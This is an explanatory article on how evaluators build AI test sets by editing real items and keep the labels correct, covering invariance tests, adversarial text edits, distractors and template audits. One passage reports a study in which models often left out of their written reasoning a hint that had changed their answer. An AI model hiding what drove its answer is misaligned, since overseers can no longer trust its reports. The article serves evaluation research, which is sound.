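# Test sets made by editing real data: keeping the labels correct and the edits realistic

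## What a perturbed test set is and how its labels can fail

A perturbed test set is a collection of items for testing an AI system that evaluators make by editing real examples. Each real example, such as an exam question, a patient note or a research proposal, is a *source item* and comes with a *label*, the answer that the test set treats as correct. An edit, or *perturbation*, is a deliberate and usually small change, such as an added sentence, a different name or a missing clause. Evaluators show the edited item to a model and score the reply against a label, so the score means little if that label is wrong. They either carry the label over from the source item or derive it from the edit.

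Even a small edit can make a label wrong. Suppose a hospital wants to test a model that reads triage notes, the short records staff use to decide how soon a patient needs care. One note describes a 58-year-old woman who has been vomiting for two days, keeps down some water and has no chest pain. A clinician has labelled it "family doctor within two days". An evaluator then adds the sentence "Her sister takes metformin." Metformin is a common diabetes drug, but the sister's prescription doesn't affect how soon the patient needs care, so the label is still correct.

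If the sentence is "She takes metformin", the original label may no longer be correct. The patient probably has diabetes, vomiting can dehydrate her, and metformin can build up dangerously if her kidneys aren't working well. A careful clinician might well want blood tests the same day. In that case, a model that changed its answer to "same day" would be right, but a test set that kept the original label would mark it wrong.

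### Why evaluators edit real items

The main advantage of a perturbed test set is control over what differs between two inputs. An ordinary accuracy score shows how often a model picks the right answer but little about why. As *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) argues of clinical benchmarks, a final label does not show whether a recommendation would stay the same if irrelevant context were added. A model's different answers to two triage notes can be attributed to one sentence if only that sentence differs, but unrelated notes differ in age, symptoms, wording and much else. To keep the differences small in *FLUKE*, a framework of small linguistic edits, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) computed the Levenshtein distance between each source item and its edited version (the minimum number of single-character changes that turn one into the other) and discarded edits that changed more than expected.

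Editing also yields matched pairs. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell a sound machine-learning experiment from a flawed one. Independently proposed experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to establish which is better overall. *Tampered ML* therefore takes experiments from published papers and pairs each with a near-identical copy, edited to contain one methodological flaw. The median edit changes 2% of the text.

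Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used small groups instead of pairs. A contrast set is a handful of close variants of one source item, typically with a different correct answer, and a model counts as consistent only if it gets every one right. For example, a true caption about two chow dogs face to face becomes false if "dogs" is changed to "cats" or "two" to "three".

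Edits can add cases that the original data lack. In SNLI, a well-known collection of sentence pairs, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in pairs where one sentence follows from the other. A model can therefore score well by treating those words as a sign that neither sentence follows from the other. An editor can write pairs that contain these words and where one sentence does follow. Gardner and colleagues estimate that making roughly 1,000 edited items takes about a person-week for many common language benchmarks, though the time varies widely between tasks.

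Finally, editing can extend the use of a saturated benchmark, one on which models score so high that it no longer separates them. Many researchers consider MedQA, a bank of questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam, to be saturated. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* still used it for an audit, starting from the questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form. The edited questions are only partly new, because a model that has memorised the original has already seen most of the text.

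### Three kinds of expected result

Every edit comes with an expectation about the answer. The usual terms for these expectations come from CheckList, a testing method that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020, unrelated to the clinical study of the same name). They borrowed the approach from software engineering, where testers treat a program as a black box and check its behaviour one ability at a time.

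A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple items with known answers that checks a single ability. In triage, for example, a note describing crushing chest pain, sweating and breathlessness must be classified as an emergency. Ribeiro and colleagues used such a test for negation, with sentences like "I didn't love the food", and one commercial sentiment analysis system failed 76.4% of the items.

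An *invariance test* applies an edit that should not change the correct answer, and the model fails if its output changes. For example, swapping one city for another in a tweet to an airline should not change the sentiment, and adding "Her sister takes metformin" should not change the triage decision.

A *directional expectation test* applies an edit that should move the answer in a stated way. For example, adding "You are lame." to the tweet must not make the sentiment more positive. The edit "She takes metformin" also suits this kind of test. The evaluator may not know whether the patient now needs same-day care, but can be fairly confident that she does not need care less urgently. That weaker claim is much easier to defend than a new label.

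Invariance and directional tests work on unlabelled data because they compare a model's outputs before and after the edit. However, a model can pass an invariance test by giving the same wrong answer twice. A perturbed benchmark is stricter because it scores the answer after the edit against a label. Both the invariance test and the benchmark rely on the same assumption about how the edit affects the correct answer. If an added sentence is assumed to leave the correct decision unchanged but actually changes it, a model that correctly changes its answer will fail the invariance test and be marked wrong on the benchmark.

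Evaluators produce items in bulk with a *template*, a reusable pattern with slots that they fill differently for each item. *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation* (Bhatt, Jain and colleagues, 2021) gives the pattern "I {POSITIVE VERB} {ACTIVITY}", which yields 12 sentences from three verbs and four activities. A template can also generate edits. For example, evaluators can add "Her {relative} takes {drug}" to every note the hospital has. If the template is badly chosen, that single mistake can spoil hundreds of labels.

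An edit is *label-preserving* if the original label is still correct afterwards. Many such edits insert a *distractor*, material that should have no bearing on the correct answer. In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) added distractors to MedQA questions, and accuracy fell by up to 17.9%. In one question, a man is drowsy, slurs his speech and smells of alcohol. The distractor is a sentence about his aunt's friend, who carries candy because of low blood sugar. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, wrongly diagnosed the man with low blood sugar and cited the candy.

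A medical fact about someone other than the patient can still affect the correct answer. In the 2025 preprint of the MedQA audit, the instructions for the model that wrote the distractors forbid sentences that directly involve the patient, because these could interfere with the diagnosis. That rule excludes "She takes metformin" but allows "Her sister has been vomiting since the same meal", which points to food poisoning. Even "Her sister takes metformin" could matter if the question were whom to screen for diabetes, because the disease runs in families. Whether an edit preserves the label therefore depends on the item and the question as well as the added words.

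### Edits that create the label

With a *planted error*, the evaluator makes an item wrong or worse on purpose, and the edit supplies the label. For example, the evaluator might change "within two days" to "within two months" in the clinician's plan for the vomiting patient, then ask a model which plan is better. The original should be better, so nobody needs to label the pair.

Such a label makes a comparative claim. For Ebadian and colleagues, the tampered experiment must be less sound than the published one in the respect they changed, but the published one need not be perfect. The label is still wrong if the edit changes the text without making the plan worse, as when "within two days" becomes "within 48 hours". The annotation scheme in *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' work on images, puts such edits in a "score invariant" category, alongside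 valid, incorrect, irrelevant and unsure.

Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, aimed for edits that lower quality on only one criterion. For example, changing "Cameron is the director of Titanic" to "Kate is the director of Titanic" makes the sentence false but keeps it grammatical. They also collected human judgements for every type of edit, to measure how much it would change a person's score.

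### Why the label is an inference

In the triage example, a clinician made a decision about the original note, but nobody made one about the note with the extra sentence. The evaluator infers the edited note's label by assuming that the original label was right and that the edit affects the answer as expected. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, describe the same step in software that makes test images by slightly changing an image with a known label and assuming the label still applies. They call the difficulty of knowing the right answer for a new item the oracle problem. The oracle, or *reference judgement*, is the standard that determines which answer is correct, which may be a calculation, a rule or the judgement of competent experts.

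*It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (2026) formally defines what it means for edits to preserve a label. Let *a\** be the true answer to a question *q* about an image *x*. A set of edits *t*₁, …, *t*ₘ is label-preserving if *a\** is also the correct answer to *q* about each edited image *tᵢ*(*x*). The paper describes its edits, such as crops and masks over the background, as label-preserving by construction. That is true of a crop that still contains the evidence, but a low-compute heuristic chooses where to crop, so whether the label is preserved for a given image is an empirical question.

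A small edit can greatly change what a text means. Deleting "no" from "no chest pain" reverses the meaning. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) warns that changes to negation, time words or the stage of a disease can drastically alter a clinical statement without showing up in the usual text-similarity scores.

An evaluator can check whether the original labels still hold by measuring how often an edit changes the correct decision. Suppose the evaluator inserts "Her {relative} takes {drug}" into 200 triage notes, and clinicians judge each note before and after the edit. If the correct decision changes in four notes, the *template impact* is 2%. Changes in a *model's* decisions are not counted, even if there are 30, because they reflect the model's behavior. An evaluator who had decided in advance to tolerate 3% could call this a *low-impact template* and keep the original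 labels.

The *label validity rate* is the share of edited items whose assigned label is correct, and here it may well be lower than 98%. If six of the other notes were mislabeled from the start and the edit did not happen to correct them, ten of the 200 labels are wrong and the rate is 95%. Disputed labels cause the same problem. Bhatt and colleagues found that people can disagree about what counts as offensive even with detailed guidelines, and that this ambiguity carries over into the templates they write.

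A *label audit* estimates the label validity rate by having people or models check a sample or all of the items. For *INFACT* (2026), a benchmark of questions about videos, three annotators working blind answered 200 edited items for each type of edit. The audit checks separately whether each question still has a clear answer and whether that answer is the original one. *DecisionRobust* (2026) requires two outside language models to each recover the original answer without seeing it, and people later review every text edit.

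### Wrong labels and unrealistic items

Besides having a correct label, an edited item should have *realism*, meaning that it could plausibly arise in the setting the test represents. Realism is independent of whether the label is correct. If the evaluator always keeps the original label, edits to the triage note can produce realistic items with correct or incorrect labels, and unrealistic items with either.

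| Edit to the triage note | Could a real note contain it? | Is "family doctor within two days" still correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Add "Her sister takes metformin." | Yes | Yes |
| Add "She takes metformin and has passed no urine since yesterday." | Yes | No |
| Add "Her aunt's fish had a heart attack." | Hardly | Yes |
| Change "has no chest pain" to "has big chest pain" | Hardly | No |

The fish example comes almost word for word from Vishwanath and colleagues, who used it to illustrate the kind of sentence they wanted. They concede that their machine-written distractors may not capture real clinical talk, but point out that software now drafts notes from live conversations, so stray remarks can end up in the notes. This is a fair defence of including chatter about relatives, but a weaker defence of including the fish. A model that gets an answer wrong because of the fish has made a real mistake,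 but that mistake is little guide to how often the model would be misled in a clinic.

Realistic items with wrong labels are harder to spot. Riccio and Tonella found that people mostly recognised the pictures produced by the image generator Sinvad as house numbers, but only 9% of the recognisable ones still showed the digit given by their label. Another tool, DLFuzz, altered handwritten digits. An automatic check rejected most of the results as unlike the original data, but people could still read them, and nearly every label was still correct.

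Researchers define "validity" differently. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) call a text valid if people still give it the original label, and natural if it seems to come from a human writer. They asked participants about the two separately. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the task, even if it isn't the original one, and they treat realism separately.

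Automatic checks do not remove the need for separate tests. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) used human assessors because the available software checks only whether an input resembles the training data, not whether its label has changed. In medicine, realism now has its own review, *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, by Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026).

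Making an edit more realistic can make its label less reliable, and vice versa. An absurd distractor is safe for the label because any clinician would ignore it. The more an added sentence resembles what patients and nurses really mention, such as a relative's illness, a drug in the house or a recent meal, the more likely it is to affect the correct decision.

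## Deciding what the correct answer is after an edit

Before editing, an evaluator should write down why each kind of edit ought to leave the label correct. A written reason gives experts something specific to dispute. It also exposes edits whose only justification is that they look harmless.

### The condition for keeping a label

Let *x* be a source item, *T* an edit and *O* the reference judgement, so that *O*(*x*) is the correct answer to the source item. The edit preserves the label when

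*O*(*T*(*x*)) = *O*(*x*).

To keep a stored label *y*, the evaluator also needs *y* = *O*(*x*), because the original label may itself be wrong.

An edit can also leave an item with no correct answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) adds a value, ⊥, to its reference judgement for inputs that nobody can label. A triage note that no longer mentions how long the patient has been vomiting or whether she keeps down water might be one of these, because a careful clinician would ask before deciding.

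Evaluators do not always want the answer to stay the same, and each expectation has its own condition.

| Edit to the triage item | Expected result | What must be true | Written reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "Her sister takes metformin." | Same label | *O*(*T*(*x*)) = *O*(*x*) | Urgency depends on the patient's own condition |
| Add "She takes metformin." | Same urgency or higher | *O*(*T*(*x*)) is at least as urgent as *O*(*x*) | The drug adds a risk and removes none |
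| Change "two days" of vomiting to "eight days" | "Same day" | *O*(*T*(*x*)) = "same day" | A hospital rule requires same-day care after a week of vomiting |
| Change "within two days" to "within two months" in the plan | Original plan is better | *O* ranks *x* above *T*(*x*) | A long delay cannot help a patient who is still vomiting |

### Why a small edit is not enough

One shortcut is to make the edit very small and assume, without checking, that the correct answer stays the same. Researchers long did this with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. Strictly, an altered input *x*′ fools a model *f* when *f*(*x*′) ≠ *O*(*x*′), where *O*(*x*′) is the reference judgement of the correct answer for *x*′. Checking this requires a reference judgement for every altered input, so researchers usually just limited the distance between *x*′ and the original input *x*.

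Tramèr and colleagues showed what goes wrong. For an input *x* with correct label *y*, they define the size of the smallest class-changing perturbation as

ε\*(*x*) = min { ‖Δ‖ : *O*(*x* + Δ) ∉ {*y*, ⊥} }.

ε\*(*x*) is the size of the smallest change Δ that gives the input a different correct answer. Suppose a robustness test passes a model only if it keeps answering *y* for every change up to size ε. If ε is larger than ε\*(*x*), those changes include at least one after which *y* is wrong. The test then fails a model that answers the changed input correctly and passes one that always answers *y*.

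Choosing a smaller ε avoids that problem, but the test then leaves out larger changes that preserve the answer, and a model may get those wrong. Both problems would disappear if every input with the same correct answer as *x* were closer to *x* than every input with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance with this property aligned with the oracle, and any other distance misaligned. Character counts are clearly misaligned for triage notes. Deleting "no" from "no chest pain" removes only two letters and can change the decision, while adding a whole sentence about the sister's prescription doesn't change it.

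Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance perfectly aligned with the correct labels is as hard as solving the original task. With such a distance, a program could correctly label any new input by copying the label of the nearest known example.

The researchers demonstrated the problem on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Changing 20 pixels, for example, turned a 3 into a 5. In one experiment, a program altered 100 digits, using the nearest images of other digits as a guide and changing no pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers altered others by hand within the same limit. Forty people then labelled altered and unaltered digits. At least 70% of them agreed on a new digit for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

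The team then tested a model with a mathematical proof of robustness. For 87% of the test images, the proof guaranteed that the model would keep giving the original label after any change within the limit. On the program's 100 images, the model matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with people just 12% of the time, about as often as guessing among ten digits would. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed the original label even when an edit had changed the correct one.

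Keeping the original labels can also make the wrong models look better. On images where the program's edits had changed the correct digit, an ordinary model agreed with people 51% of the time, while five models designed to withstand small changes agreed between 8% and 27% of the time.

These images came from a deliberate search for edits that change the answer, so the 37% is not a good estimate of how often ordinary edits do. MNIST is also unusually simple, and Tramèr and colleagues chose it because models had not yet become robust to large changes on harder data sets. But they also give an example from ordinary photographs, in which replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple can change the image by the same amount, on a standard measure, as adding noise that nobody can see.

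### Preserving the meaning

Many methods for altering text try to preserve its meaning instead of just limiting the size of the change. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, sorted the requirements that such methods may impose into four groups, which they illustrated with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?":

- **Semantics:** the meaning stays the same. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks this requirement.
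- **Grammaticality:** the edit adds no grammatical errors, such as "Shall I compares thee".
- **Overlap:** the new text shares most of its characters with the old one.
- **Non-suspicion:** a reader would not suspect tampering, as they might on seeing "Am I gonna compare thee".

Morris and colleagues examined two programs, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier's output changes. Earlier studies had often asked people how similar the original and edited texts were. Morris and colleagues thought this misleading, because texts that differ by a few words can seem similar and still mean different things. They instead asked people to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), whether the edits preserved the meaning, and proposed a minimum average of 4. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70.

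An edit to one film review changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's output changed from positive to negative, which counted as a successful attack. But a human reader might well have judged the edited review negative too, so the original label may no longer have been correct.

The team next adjusted TextFooler until its edits matched human judgement better. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between the old and new sentences, and added a grammar checker. On three sets of reviews, the average meaning rating rose to between 3.94 and 4.18. Across five data sets, the attack's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. The similarity requirements caused most of this drop, since removing the grammar checker raised the success rate by less than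 two percentage points.

This fall does not mean that most of the original attacks had wrong labels, because a stricter filter also rejects some harmless edits, and people were rating the meaning of each text, not its label. In an example from Morris and colleagues, the task is to classify a passage as Modern or Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label.

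An edit can also damage a text's meaning without changing its correct label. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, had people rate the sentiment of edited film reviews. When TextFooler's edits fooled the classifier, 93% of the reviews kept their original sentiment, even though Morris and colleagues had found that such edits often damage the meaning. In one review, "dullest movies" became "neatest movies", and readers still gave it the most negative rating possible.

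A meaning check is a useful filter, but the evaluator still has to determine whether the label depends on something the edit changed.

### Choosing edits by the model's reaction

Mozes and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people could edit texts to fool a classifier better than programs could. They asked crowdworkers to replace individual words in 170 film reviews so that the classifier would misjudge the sentiment. The workers saw the classifier's response after each attempt and were told to preserve the meaning and keep the grammar correct. They fooled the classifier about half the time. But when other people rated the results, only 58% of the successful edits had kept the original sentiment, compared with 82% to 93% for four programs. The 58% may be slightly too high, because the analysis left out 80 texts whose average rating was exactly neutral.

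Among the workers' *unsuccessful* edits, 90% kept the sentiment. The gap probably arises because a reasonably good classifier changes its prediction when the sentiment changes. In some of the "successes", therefore, the classifier was right and the label was out of date. The programs' edits showed the same pattern, with smaller gaps.

Building a hard test set by keeping only the edits that change a model's answer tends to raise the share of wrong labels. A label audit has to cover the items that were kept, because an audit of all the edits the evaluator tried would underestimate that share.

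### Calculating the answer

A label is most reliable when the evaluator can calculate it. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built the GSM-DC benchmark from graphs in which each node is a quantity and each link shows how one quantity depends on another. A program first fixes the chain of quantities that leads to the answer, then adds distractors outside it. A distractor may depend on quantities in the chain, but nothing in the chain depends on a distractor, so adding distractors cannot change the answer.

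In one problem, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The number of T&T Supermarkets on the Engineering Campus is a distractor. Most readers would calculate 4 × 4 = 16 Meat Markets, but the benchmark's answer is 1 because it does all arithmetic modulo 5, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 5.

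The instructions for general-purpose models state that rule, so 1 is the correct answer for them. If another evaluator copied the question without the instructions, the correct answer would be 16. A calculated label is reliable only to the extent that the calculation matches what the model was asked to do.

With this rule, wrong labels are unlikely to explain a model's errors. On problems that take five steps, Grok-3-Beta, a model from xAI, got every step right 43% of the time with one distractor and 19% with fifteen. However, the problems are less realistic, because Yang and colleagues generated them from scratch and few people would write sentences like theirs.

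Other benchmarks start from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. GSM-Symbolic turns the problems into templates and changes the names and numbers, so the answers usually need recalculating. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) instead rewrites the story but keeps the calculation and the answer. For instance, a problem about a spreading plague became one about a spreading rumour.

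Singh and colleagues used a program to check that the numbers in each new story matched the original. This check misses changes in how the numbers are related. "Tom has 12 apples and buys 3" contains the same numbers as "Tom has 12 apples and eats 3", but the answers are 15 and 9. The researchers therefore also used a language model as a judge and had two people review every item. Fewer than 3% of the items fell below their quality threshold, and they published only the items that passed.

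The human review was especially important because GSM-SEM also filters problems by how models perform on them. At its strictest setting, the filter removes every new problem that all three reference models solve. Faulty problems are more likely than sound ones to survive such a filter, for the same reason as in the film review study.

### Keeping the same set of correct answers

Most questions about patients, laws or research plans have no formula that gives the correct answer, but an evaluator can still state precisely what an edit must not change. *JevOut* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) required each addition to preserve the set of correct answers. If *A*(*x*) is that set for the original question *x*, and *T*(*x*) is the edited question, the condition is *A*(*T*(*x*)) = *A*(*x*). When a question has one correct option, that option must remain the only correct one, so an edit that makes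 a second option equally correct violates the condition.

This rule allows an edit to add a relevant new fact, as long as the correct answer stays the same. In the triage example, "Her sister has been vomiting since the same meal" is medically relevant, but the original decision may still be right.

Xu and colleagues tested four "decision models", which assign a probability to each option on a fixed list. On a question about climate ethics, one of them, Jev, assigned the correct answer a probability of 0.97. After a sentence about effects on future generations was added, it assigned a wrong answer a probability of 0.54. For each question that a model had answered correctly, a program searched for additions that would make the model choose one particular wrong option. It succeeded within 64 attempts for 61.4% to 73.2% of the questions, depending on the model.

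The language model that wrote the additions was instructed to make the wrong option seem more plausible without making it correct. The difference can be small, and the search rewarded additions that shifted the tested model's answer. A separate run of the same language model checked each addition by solving the edited question, without being told which wrong option the addition was meant to favor.

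Three annotators then judged 250 successful additions and 100 that had passed the automatic check but not led the model to the chosen option, without knowing which were which. An addition counted as valid if at least two annotators found that it read naturally, left the original answer uniquely correct and introduced no decisive evidence for another answer. Of the successful additions, 229 (91.6%) were valid, as were 93% of the unsuccessful ones. The similar rates suggest that the search did not succeed mainly by changing the correct answer. Even if about 8% of the successes were invalid, the search would still have misled each model on more than half of its questions.

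The check depends on what the annotators know, and some of the questions are at graduate level. It also doesn't establish how confident a model should be. New evidence can make the best answer less certain without replacing it, so a model may sensibly assign that answer a lower probability. Xu and colleagues don't penalise this, because they count only a switch to the wrong option as a failure.

### Labels that depend on a norm

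Some labels rest on the judgment that a feature *ought* not to affect the answer. For *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), clinical experts wrote neutral notes about invented patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia. The team then replaced up to 21 passages in each note with stigmatizing versions that expressed doubt, blame or contempt.

Nine language models read the notes and chose among four treatment options, scored from 0 (most dismissive) to 100 (most comprehensive). All nine tended to choose less intensive treatment after reading the stigmatizing notes, and even one stigmatizing sentence produced a statistically significant shift.

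The study compares a model's choices on the reworded note with its choices on the neutral note, without an answer key. It can therefore show that the wording made a difference, but not which treatment was best. Calling the difference a bias also assumes that a note-writer's attitude should not affect a patient's care.

Asking doctors what they would do cannot establish that claim. Huang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which doctors who read stigmatizing notes also treated patients less aggressively. If the reference judgement were whatever most doctors decide, the test set could label a biased decision as correct.

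The claim also applies only if the edit changed nothing except the attitude. Huang and colleagues say that objective clinical measurements, such as vital signs and laboratory results, stayed the same, but some of their paired passages differ in more than tone.

| Neutral note | Stigmatizing note | What else may have changed |
|---|---|---|
| "still has 10/10 pain" | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" | Very little |
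| "has remained abstinent from alcohol" | "claims to have remained abstinent from alcohol" | Whether the abstinence is a fact or only the patient's report |
| "has about 8–10 pain crises per year" | "is narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" | The number of crises is missing, and drug dependence is new |

The second pair comes from the patient with cirrhosis, and one decision in his case is whether to refer him for a liver transplant evaluation. Doctors commonly consider alcohol use when they assess patients for a transplant, so a model that responds to "claims" may be responding to weaker evidence as well as to the writer's attitude. One could reasonably argue that doubt is no reason to withhold the referral, because the evaluation itself is the right place to check the patient's account. But that is a medical argument about this particular edit, and the general principle that tone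 should not matter does not settle it. Clinicians could sort the pairs by whether the facts match, and the evaluator could then report the results for the matching pairs separately.

The same difficulty arises in fairness tests that swap a patient's sex, race or name. Changing "man" to "woman" in a note about a vomiting 30-year-old makes pregnancy a possible cause. Huang and colleagues accounted for such differences by making every patient with sickle cell disease Black, citing data on who has the disease in the United States, while varying race for three other conditions.

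### Inserted opinions

Another common edit adds somebody's opinion, such as "A professor thinks the answer is C." This adds no fact about the subject, so the original label is still correct. However, a model that changes its answer after this edit has not necessarily made a reasoning mistake.

Consider a reader who is choosing among four options and gives B a 40% chance of being correct, C 30%, and A and D 15% each. The professor is right 80% of the time and, when wrong, is equally likely to choose any of the other three options. After the reader learns that the professor chose C, its probability rises to

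(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.0667) ≈ 84%.

Here 0.0667 is the chance that the professor picks C when a particular other option is correct. The reader should switch to C, even if the answer turns out to be B. A reader who was already 99% sure of B, with the remaining 1% spread evenly, should stay with B, which is then about 95% likely. Switching to C after the same edit can therefore be a mistake for a confident model but reasonable for an unsure one.

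The original answer key may also contain errors. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) inserted six kinds of hint, including suggested answers, into 498 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 300 came from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge in which about 6.7% of the labels are wrong. At that rate, about 20 of the 300 would have a wrong label, so a suggested answer that contradicts the key could occasionally be right.

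Young's main measure avoids both problems because it does not depend on which answer is correct or whether deferring was wise. It is how often models acknowledged a hint in their written reasoning when the hint had changed their answer. Across twelve models, the rate was 53.9% for hints that suggested an answer.

When an edit adds someone's opinion to a question, an evaluator who wants to score the answers themselves can limit the test to questions that the model answers correctly and confidently without the opinion. Alternatively, the evaluator can state in the question that the person picked an answer at random, so the model has no reason to defer to them.

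## Choosing templates that leave the answer alone

Evaluators usually apply an edit through a template, so a mistake in the template recurs in every item made from it. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh, 2022) describes a gender-bias benchmark with about two million items and only one template. Each item pairs a sentence such as "A doctor bought a coat" with one such as "A woman bought a coat". The label is always "neutral", because the first sentence leaves open whether the second is true. If the list of subjects included "actress", the label would be wrong in every item that paired "actress" with "woman".

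The same repetition makes templates quick to check, since one careful review can clear hundreds of items. But those items are not independent pieces of evidence. In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) generated 2,250 engineering problems from 150 templates and compared eleven models on them. When they treated each template as one unit, 36 of the 55 pairs of models differed reliably. Treating every problem as independent raised that number to 45.

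### Selecting low-impact templates

Suppose the hospital wants templates that change the correct triage decision in fewer than 2% of notes. It first writes more templates than it needs, say 20, ranging from "Her {relative} takes {drug}" to "The bus was {number} minutes late". It then applies each template to 40 notes, filling the slots at random.

The notes should vary in the patient's age, complaint and urgency, because a template can be harmless in most notes and matter greatly in a few. "Her grandmother takes glipizide" has no bearing on an adult's sprained ankle, but it could explain why a toddler is drowsy. Glipizide is a diabetes drug, and a small child who swallows even one tablet can develop dangerously low blood sugar.

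Clinicians decide on the correct triage for each note before and after the edit, and the hospital counts how often the two differ. It can drop a template that changes the correct triage or revise it, for example by using the template about relatives' drugs only for adult patients. A revised template needs a new test on other notes.

Suppose the hospital keeps only the templates with no changes in 40 notes. Their true impact may still be well above zero. If a template changes the correct decision in a share *p* of notes, the chance of seeing no change in *n* random notes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest impact that a clean result leaves plausible, a one-sided 95% bound:

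*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

For 40 clean notes the bound is 7.2%. Getting it below 2% takes about 150 clean notes.

Picking the templates with the best scores can also select some that scored well by luck. Suppose that, unknown to the hospital, 12 of its templates have a true impact of 0.2%, five have 4% and three have 20%. The table shows how many of each the hospital can expect to keep if it requires no changes in the 40 notes and then none in 150 fresh ones.

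| True impact | Templates written | Left after 40 notes | Left after 150 fresh notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 12 | 11.1 | 8.2 |
| 4% | 5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 20% | 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

All 12 or so templates that survive the first round have a measured impact of exactly zero, but one of them probably has a true impact of 4%. Recounting the first 40 notes would not reveal it, because it survived by showing no impact on those notes. Fresh notes would almost certainly reveal it.

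The second round also removes about three good templates that happen to change the answer on an unusual note. A hospital can allow one changed answer per template, but it should decide this in advance and test each template on 236 fresh notes to keep the same 2% bound.

This procedure is not always worth the effort. The first round takes 800 comparisons and the second about 1,800, so if the finished test set will have fewer than about 2,600 items, checking every item takes no more work and shows whether each label is correct, instead of only giving a bound on the error rate. Selecting templates is worthwhile when the hospital wants to apply its eight or so surviving templates to thousands of notes.

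The hospital could also run a smaller second round. If it spreads 150 fresh notes evenly over the 12 remaining templates and finds no changes, it can conclude that their *average* impact is below 2%, which may be enough for a single overall score. But each template gets only 12 or 13 notes, and one with a 4% impact would show no changes about 60% of the time, so results for individual templates would need the larger check.

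All these bounds apply only to notes like those sampled, and only to changes that the clinicians notice.

### The model's reaction is a different measure

Template impact does not count changes in a model's decisions. When an edit leaves the correct answer alone, those changes are the failures the test is meant to find, so an evaluator who drops templates for causing them can remove the effect under study. Suppose two of eight valid templates make a model change its answer 16% of the time and the other six do so 1% of the time. The average is nearly 5%. Without those two templates it is 1%, and the model looks robust only because of which templates the evaluator kept.

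Selecting in the opposite direction makes a test harder. *EXCISE* (2026) describes a version of MedQA with distractors chosen for their effect on models. These lowered accuracy more than distractors drawn at random from the same candidates. As in the film review study, this selection can also favour edits that change the correct answer, so the finished items need an audit. Two doctoral students in geriatric epidemiology reviewed 100 items and agreed on every one about whether the added sentence changed the correct option. They did not review a matching sample of random distractors.

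Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, come closer to ranking templates by validity. They collected 191 rules from earlier papers, each pairing an edit with its expected effect on the output, and ran 36 of them in about 560,000 tests on three language models. On average, the models violated the rules 18% of the time. The researchers checked 937 of these apparent failures by hand and judged about 60% to be real faults.

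Cho and colleagues suggest that developers first run the rules that produced many failures and few false alarms. One of these rules puts a text's nouns and adjectives in capitals, which should make its sentiment stronger.

However, a false-alarm rate depends on the model as well as on the template's impact. Suppose a template changes the correct decision in 20 of 1,000 notes, so its impact is 2% whichever model is tested. A good model changes its answer in those 20 notes and, wrongly, in 20 others, so half of its apparent failures are false alarms. A weaker model changes its answer in the same 20 notes and, wrongly, in 180 others, so its false-alarm rate is only 10%. A ranking of templates by false-alarm rate can therefore go out of date as models improve.

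No study seems to have compared the label validity rate of a test set built from selected templates with that of one built from the whole pool. The case for selecting templates rests on the arithmetic above and on evidence that some edits make labels wrong far more often than others.

### More edits per item

The number of edits matters as well as their type. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, deleted random words from texts in five data sets, including TREC, where the task is to say what type of answer a question calls for. Three annotators checked the edited questions, at about a minute each, until they had 200 usable ones. They had to check more questions to reach 200 when more words were deleted.

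| Words deleted (at most) | Questions checked | Share usable | Share expected if every deletion did the same damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 221 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 269 | 74% | 82% |
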